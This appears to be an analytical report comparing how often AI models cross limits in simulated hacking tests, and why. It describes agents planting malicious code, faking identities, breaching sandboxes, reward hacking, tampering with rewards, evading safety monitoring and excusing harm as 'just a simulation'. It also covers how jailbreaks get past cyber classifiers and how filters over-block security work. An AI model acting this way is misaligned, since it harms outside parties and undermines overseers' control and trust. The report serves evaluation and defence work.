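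## Rates of reckless behaviour across models, and its causes in training

Replaying a transcript can help explain why a model carried on with an attack, but it can't show how often a model would start one, because every replay begins after a model has gone wrong and the replays cover only a few incidents. To estimate how common the behaviour is, Anthropic and AISI have tested many models in simulated security tasks. Mythos 5 was by far the most reckless model in both organisations' hacking tests. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two organisations' rates differ by a factor of 30 to 100.

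### How an automated auditor works

Both organisations used versions of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic has released publicly. A language model called the auditor simulates everything the tested model interacts with. It writes the tested model's instructions from a short scenario description, called a seed, and invents a plausible result for each command the model issues. No command actually runs, so the tested model can publish malicious code or lie to a developer without affecting anyone. Another model then grades the transcript.

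*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built its scenarios. The team prompted a language model to write 100 seeds and told it which kinds of situation tend to produce attacks on outsiders. Each run started partway through a hacking task, with a compaction summary of work the tested model had supposedly already done. In one published example, the model has to read a file on a protected machine, and its notes describe more than 19 hours of failed attempts. The instructions list the parts of the network that are in scope, which don't include the public internet. The suggested next steps in the summaries never mentioned a supply-chain attack.

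Starting in the middle means AISI does not have to run a model for a day before it gets stuck. It also recreates the conditions of the summer's incidents, in which models often turned to outsiders after running out of legitimate options. GPT-6 Astra also went out of scope in some scenarios that AISI ran without a summary, so the behaviour does not depend entirely on having one.

Making the simulation convincing is the hard part. The auditor can return to an earlier point in a run, which AISI used to replace results that the tested model had recognised as faulty. AISI also gave the auditor simple tools for details that language models tend to get wrong, such as file hashes (strings of characters that identify a file's exact contents).

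### Anthropic's three scenarios

One of the three scenarios Anthropic built is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

The second test checks whether a model respects the limits of its sandbox during ordinary coding work, on tasks it cannot complete without probing or breaking those limits. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents have left instructions. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the test would measure a model's willingness to use them rather than its skill.

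| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
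| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

Mythos 5 performed worse than all of Anthropic's other production models only in the first scenario, which involved hacking tasks, although Anthropic concludes that it did so across all the replications. In the sandbox scenario, the older Sonnet 4.6 was worse, at 70%, and Opus 4.6 was about as bad as Mythos 5. In the Hugging Face scenario, every production model scored zero.

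The claim that newer models have improved clearly holds in the sandbox scenario, but only partly in the capture-the-flag scenario. There, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Part of that difference may be due to skill, since a weaker model may try to create a fake account and fail.

In every run with a severely harmful act, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after calling the environment a simulation, which they did less often than Mythos 5.

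In this case the models were right, which makes the results hard to interpret. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 was again reasoning towards a convenient answer, but it did not analyse these runs in detail as it had the real incident.

### AISI's 100 scenarios

AISI's scenarios concern one kind of attack, in which the model tries to get malicious code into an outsider's software project. Järviniemi and colleagues divide it into five stages: investigating a third party, preparing the attack locally, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering the code. Only the last three affect anyone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage, and the main reason given in its chain of thought when it did not carry out the attack.

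| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Runs | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
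| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail or had already met an obstacle. A more capable model with the same disposition might well have attacked. AISI suggests that greater capability partly explains the rise in rates from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's measured rate is probably also too low, because the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

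Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 could still attack occasionally, even though neither did in these tests. If the runs were independent, no attacks in 300 runs would put Opus 5.5's true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and none in 500 would put GPT-5.5's below about 0.6%. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, so the real limits are higher, and could reach 3% if repeats of a scenario always had the same result. Developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, and a model that attacked in 0.5% of runs would do so about 50 times in 10,000. Mythos 5.1's single attack is too little evidence to show that its true rate differs from Opus 5.5's.

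Anthropic's zeros on the Hugging Face scenario are even weaker evidence. The error range around the 38% figure runs from about 26% to 52%, which suggests roughly 50 runs. If the production models had as many, a zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even a much lower rate could matter, because in the real incident a single agent out of tens of thousands started the message board on the rebuilt server.

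Souly and colleagues had tested GPT-6 Astra on these scenarios a month earlier, with similar results: 29% for GPT-6 Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. In the 10 scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did this. The test software always gave the same automatic reply, telling the model to use its best judgement. GPT-6 Astra took this as permission in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

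Asking first is a good habit, but it didn't help much here because no human supervisor was there to answer and possibly refuse. Test software commonly sends automatic replies like this, so evaluators could reword them to remove one reason models wrongly believe they have permission.

Clearer instructions helped more. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", full attacks in the same 10 scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar effect on ordinary cheating in a test of 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict rules, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing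 the test's infrastructure, which is arguably worse. Clear limits take little effort to state and are worth including, but they did not eliminate the behaviour in either experiment.

### Why the same models score so differently

Opus 5 did serious harm in 31% of Anthropic's runs but attempted delivery in only 1% of AISI's runs. The rates were 33% and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and 39% and 8% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had high rates in both, at 82% and 60%.

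Some of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted a run if the model did any of several harmful things, such as faking an identity, whereas AISI's figures cover only the last stage of one attack. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. The difference in counting probably explains less of the gap for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which usually held back in AISI's runs because they considered the attack wrong or out of scope.

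The auditors may also have applied different amounts of pressure. Anthropic says its auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the measured rates are likely higher than a fixed environment would produce. AISI wrote its seeds for the same purpose, but its auditor only occasionally went back to try a different approach. Anthropic's task also had no legitimate solution, while AISI's tasks were merely difficult and had a history of failure.

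The realism of the simulation may matter most for the newer models. In Anthropic's tests, these models did serious harm only after calling the environment fake, so an unconvincing simulation would raise their rates of reckless behaviour. Mythos 5 tended to conclude that the environment was fake whatever the evidence, so the quality of the simulation probably affected its score less. This would help explain why the two sets of results agree better on Mythos 5 than on its successors, although neither organisation's results isolate the effect of realism.

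Mythos 5 behaved worst of these models on hacking tasks in two differently built tests, so that finding is fairly secure. The size of the later improvement is uncertain, because Opus 5 was less than three times better than Mythos 5 by Anthropic's measure and about 60 times better by AISI's. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a model would attack outsiders in real use, and Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its scenario occur there.

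### Better training or better recognition of tests

Two kinds of suspicion can distort a simulated test, and they tend to have opposite effects. Simulation awareness, a model's reasoning that its surroundings are not real, may raise the rate of harmful acts, because the model may be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing its behaviour, may lower the rate, because the model may behave well for the test.

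The second problem mainly affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher awareness of being tested in the newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, so they do not attribute the improvement to better alignment.

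Anthropic is more inclined to credit training. It has removed many flawed tasks from training and added others that teach models to respect limits, and an experiment described below suggests that the added tasks help. But Anthropic measured that improvement with the same kind of automated auditor, so the trained models may also have become better at spotting tests. In separate work on automated alignment training, Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

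Both explanations are probably partly right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did serious harm in about a third of Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs, so noticing that an environment is artificial does not always make them behave well. They may take a fake environment as permission to cause harm, but become cautious when they think their ethics are being tested. Such a model could be harmless in AISI's scenarios and still mistake a real company for a mock target. Separating the explanations will require scenarios that these models do not recognise as tests.

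OpenAI and outside testers reached opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. In AISI's scenarios, however, it attacked more than four times as often as Sol.

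Both findings could be correct, since a model can be more careful at routine coding and more reckless when it is stuck on a hacking task with its classifiers off. But low flag rates are not enough to support OpenAI's claim, because GPT-6 Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer.

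AISI's high rate has the opposite weakness. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking, so the 32% figure can't be used to predict what it would do on the real internet.

The result shouldn't be dismissed either. Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra sometimes called the same targets real and sometimes simulated, and sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. Some of its evidence was also false. It once decided that a hash was synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the hash had 64. The summer's incidents involved models that wrongly called their surroundings fake, so a model that does so in nearly every run and then attacks is a concern. GPT-6 Astra was also breaking the rules of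 the exercise, whether or not the targets existed.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A more recent comparison covers more companies but measures milder behaviour. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

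OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between Google's models shows that a company can achieve a low rate in one model and still ship another with a high rate.

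In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents these results as a possible warning of worse behaviour at higher stakes. The link is plausible but loose. GPT-5.5 cheated about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it never attempted to deliver malicious code in AISI's later scenarios. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that a model would not target third parties.

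The July study included one case much closer to the later incidents. AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and infers that cheating depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

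### Warnings in earlier system cards

Developers had seen milder forms of the behaviour before the summer and described them in system cards, the reports they publish when they release or announce a model. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned "by a significant margin" but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. In testing, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for user credentials.

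Anthropic was more specific in the June card for Mythos 5, writing that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's activations indicated that Mythos 5 was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. This is a stronger claim about awareness than Anthropic made about the package incident in September. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

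These warnings identified the right kind of behaviour but badly underestimated it. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8, but in the later scenarios the rates of reckless behaviour were 82% for Mythos 5 and 39% for Opus 4.8, or 60% and 8%. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its scope. An average over many ordinary tests can hide very bad behaviour in a rare situation like this one.

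In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and gives the incident disclosures as the reason. It still reports some biased reasoning in Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

### Reward hacking as a cause

OpenAI blames reward hacking for much of what its agents did. To test how faulty rewards affect a model, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own training environments where models had cheated during real training runs or where reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

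The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. It tampered with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This study also produced the variant that attacked Hugging Face in 38% of simulated runs, which the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

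OpenAI calls the more general tendency *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. That description fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how a scorer might judge them.

Anthropic's experiment is the best causal evidence available, because the models it compared differed mainly in this training. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce such attacks, but not that this caused the attacks in the summer. Every environment in the experiment was flawed, whereas a review in spring 2026 found problems in just over 10% of the environments Anthropic was using. Mythos 5 also provides mixed evidence. Unlike the reward-hacking variant, it never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it was the worst model in the capture-the-flag scenario. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause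 of its incidents.

Research on how far such habits spread is mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned on one task transfer to others in limited ways, and can pass to models trained on the first model's outputs. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI partly replicated an earlier Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other settings, but they found low rates of misalignment.

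Developers find it hard to keep these faults out of training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

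*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on another company's model, describes a more automated approach. The developers had an agent search their training environments for ways to cheat, fixed the ones it found, and repeated the process until it found no more. This can remove only the exploits the agent can find, and a later model may find others.

Cheating can also spread between agents after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating may have spread in a similar way among the hundreds of OpenAI agents that shared a message board, but this can't explain the Anthropic incidents, because each model worked alone.

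### What Anthropic found in its training data

Anthropic also looked for the cause of the biased reasoning seen in the package incident, but found no single root cause. It first wrote 12 scenarios that tend to provoke such reasoning and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 2.4 for Mythos Preview and under 2 for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But most older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 to 5.9, and some of them did far less harm in the capture-the-flag scenario than Mythos 5 did. So biased reasoning can't be the whole reason Mythos 5 stood out. Greater skill or persistence may have made the same bias more dangerous.

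Anthropic then searched the training records and found a mild form of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. The most common kind was an argument that the tests would not check something, which made up 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes. The excuse that the environment was not real made up only 0.5%.

A separate search found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by calling the environment a simulation. Most of these episodes involved mock websites and applications. Some of the tasks were broken and the intended solution was unavailable, so the model invented data, guessed passwords or reset other users' accounts. In one episode it considered that using a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because "it's a sandbox anyway".

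The websites in those tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that this may be part of the problem, because a model that trains mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. The assumption is harmless in training, where it is nearly always correct, but it was wrong during the incidents, and outsiders were harmed.

The training records do not show the habit steadily strengthening. In the mock-website tasks, the simulation excuse fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 ended its training at 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5, yet behaved much better afterwards. Anthropic concludes that its training does not obviously encourage biased reasoning. That is reasonable for the average, but a few environments could still have rewarded such reasoning while the average fell, and the count depends on an AI classifier recognising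 the excuse.

### The training that Mythos 5 missed

The most concrete lead on a cause is that Anthropic had early versions of training environments that teach a model to accept failure, but left them out of training. In one type, Anthropic alters a normal task so that a legitimate obstacle makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it stops without trying to get round the obstacle. Several models later attacked outsiders in almost exactly this situation.

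Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these environments and one without. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic's employees found it much more usable. Anthropic had weak evidence that the environments made models lazy, so it released the second version. Anthropic now says that removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

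A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training, which averaged about 5.2 on the scale of biased reasoning, and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The set was larger than the one Anthropic had during the original training, so the experiment doesn't establish how much those few environments would have helped. The penalty for asking questions may also have mattered, since a model that learns not to check with its user is less likely to ask whether a target is in scope. Anthropic has not reported testing the penalty's effect separately.

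### AISI's hypothesis about task completion

AISI has proposed a more general cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models whose conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions let them finish the task. For example, a model that is unsure whether an action is allowed might finish the task and earn a reward if it decides the action is allowed, but earn nothing if it decides otherwise. Over many tasks, training would then reinforce the convenient conclusion whether or not it was true. This could happen without designers meaning to reward dishonesty or the model meaning to be dishonest.

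The hypothesis explains why every clearly invalid argument AISI recorded favoured carrying on. It also fits the finding that rewarding models for stopping helps, since the reward removes the advantage of concluding that they should continue. Anthropic's training records are some evidence against it, because biased reasoning should then have become more common during training, and it did not. The hypothesis may still be right if models acquire the habit early, or if the habit shows mainly in tasks much longer than those used in training. AISI calls its evidence indirect because it has no access to the developers' training data, and recommends that researchers with access investigate further.

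## Refusal training and cyber classifiers under test

Training can make a model less reckless, but no developer has yet shown that training alone makes a model safe to run. Companies therefore add filters and monitoring to the products they sell. Developers built most of these safeguards to stop people misusing the model, and only recently added some that target the model's own conduct.

### Why security requests are hard to sort

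A company that wants to fix its software must first find the flaws, and it often needs a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious. An attacker takes the same steps, so a request to look for weaknesses in code reads the same whoever sends it. According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorisation. A filter that checks only the text of a request can't verify either, because anyone can claim to have permission.

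An attacker can also split a task into harmless-looking steps. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful whole.

Attackers are rare, which makes the problem worse, because most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would block about 11 requests in every 1,000, and 10 of them would come from legitimate users.

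### Anthropic's four categories

Claude Fable 5, which went on general release in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The safeguards therefore determine how much of Mythos 5's hacking skill the public can use.

Its cyber classifiers work in two stages, as SC Media describes. The first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and the second applies a further classifier. When they block a request, the system sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

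| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
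| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

Anthropic calls this precautionary blocking a *safety margin*. The classifiers block requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also limits the damage from a partial failure, because someone who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material.

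The rule on finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. If widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find and fix it. The reasoning is sound, but the standard is difficult to apply, since a classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and says Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities but otherwise has similar blocks.

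### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 restricts cyber work partly according to its scale and autonomy. It allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits malware and certain high-risk research, such as long autonomous searches for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on third parties' live systems.

Refusal training is the first layer of protection. OpenAI says a separate system then checks the conversation in two steps. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, called a safety reasoner, compares the response with OpenAI's policy and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's activations while that model generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while it checks.

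Keeping the filters separate from the main model helps because a prompt that gets the model to comply may still be blocked by the filters. OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, which can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. It may then tighten the filters for an account or suspend it.

Users who verify their identity and purpose can get some of the otherwise blocked help through the Daybreak programme. They are still monitored, and the most dangerous requests are still blocked. Google appears to divide access in a similar way. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash is available only through a separate access tier.

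### Attempts to break the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. A serious cyberattack may take an agent hundreds of steps, and needing a new jailbreak for every step would soon make the attack too slow and laborious.

AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, although doing so now takes longer. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Computer Weekly, covering an AISI report on trends, describes a similar rise from minutes to several hours. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models are not automatically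 harder to jailbreak, so the gains probably come from developers' work on safeguards.

According to OpenAI, by the summer of 2026 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, apparently without any loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these jailbreaks, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

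Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and saw the classifiers' decisions as they happened. A real attacker would have none of this help and would probably need much longer than a few hours. But attackers have months to try after a release, and one who finds a working method can share it with the rest.

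OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a security benchmark:

- With no jailbreak and blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks.
- With the jailbreak and blocking off, it solved 83.0%.
- With the jailbreak and the original safeguards on, it solved 10.0%.
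- After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it solved none.

The jailbroken model kept almost all of its skill, so nearly all of the protection came from the blocking system. The final result of zero shows only that OpenAI had closed off this particular attack.

In a separate test on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk security content, compared with 94.8% for biology. The security figure may be lower partly because harmful and legitimate security work overlap so much, though the two sets of examples may also have differed in difficulty.

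A filter that misses 19.4% of harmful responses can still stop a long attack if its misses are independent, because the chance of missing five in a row would be 0.194 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,600. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it removes that independence. If it gets one response past the filter, it will probably get the next one past too.

GPT-6 Astra's refusal training is considerably stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the outer filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial security prompts, and Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so familiarity with the same tricks probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

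OpenAI's searches still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. Four private testing organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which cover both whether the model breaks the policy and whether it keeps its skill. The evidence for Astra is better than for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI expects that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

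### The dispute over Fable 5

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), by contrast, says someone bypassed the model's safeguards within days.

The most consequential finding came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, which a later section covers.

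Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 also found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration, as could every other model in the comparison. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 30 June, the company said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

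Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its filters were supposed to block, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that what they obtained would have been little use to an attacker who already had an older model.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
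- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the overall score is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

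Such a scale would help a government decide whether a reported jailbreak is an emergency. But scores fall as other companies release more capable models, even if those models have made attacks easier for everyone. Developers also have an interest in giving their own jailbreaks low scores, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the scoring.

### How much legitimate work the filters block

The clearest figures come from OpenAI, which measured how often its models completed defensive security tasks with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a form of verified access:

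| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Each model did far better with verified access, so the standard safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, must account for most of the failures in the first column. An unverified defender who asks Astra to write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real can expect it to fail nearly every time.

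With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Verified access still leaves some restrictions in place. In a separate test of broader hacking requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of them, which OpenAI regards as the intended result.

Digital Today reports that Anthropic estimated false positives affected under 5% of all Fable 5 sessions. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so a rate below 5% could still mean that the filters block a large share of legitimate security work. The estimate may also include sessions that the classifiers were right to block, because Anthropic can't always know what a user intended. It dates from before the new classifier, which added more false positives.

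Results for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, show why robustness scores need a matching measure of false refusals. Luna refused 87.5% of the adversarial security prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind.

### Checking the safeguards against the incidents

Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the transcripts of three of its four break-ins, all except the January case. The safeguards included the cyber classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, as well as auto mode and an offline monitor. Auto mode, a filter in the coding product Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs and denies those it classifies as dangerous. The offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards.

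| Incident | Cyber classifiers | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Would have blocked it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Would have blocked it | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| The internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Would have flagged it |

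The classifiers' perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because all of them triggered on the instructions for the exercise, which described an offensive hacking task. This happened within the first 7,000 tokens, so they would have stopped the authorised test before the model had done anything wrong.

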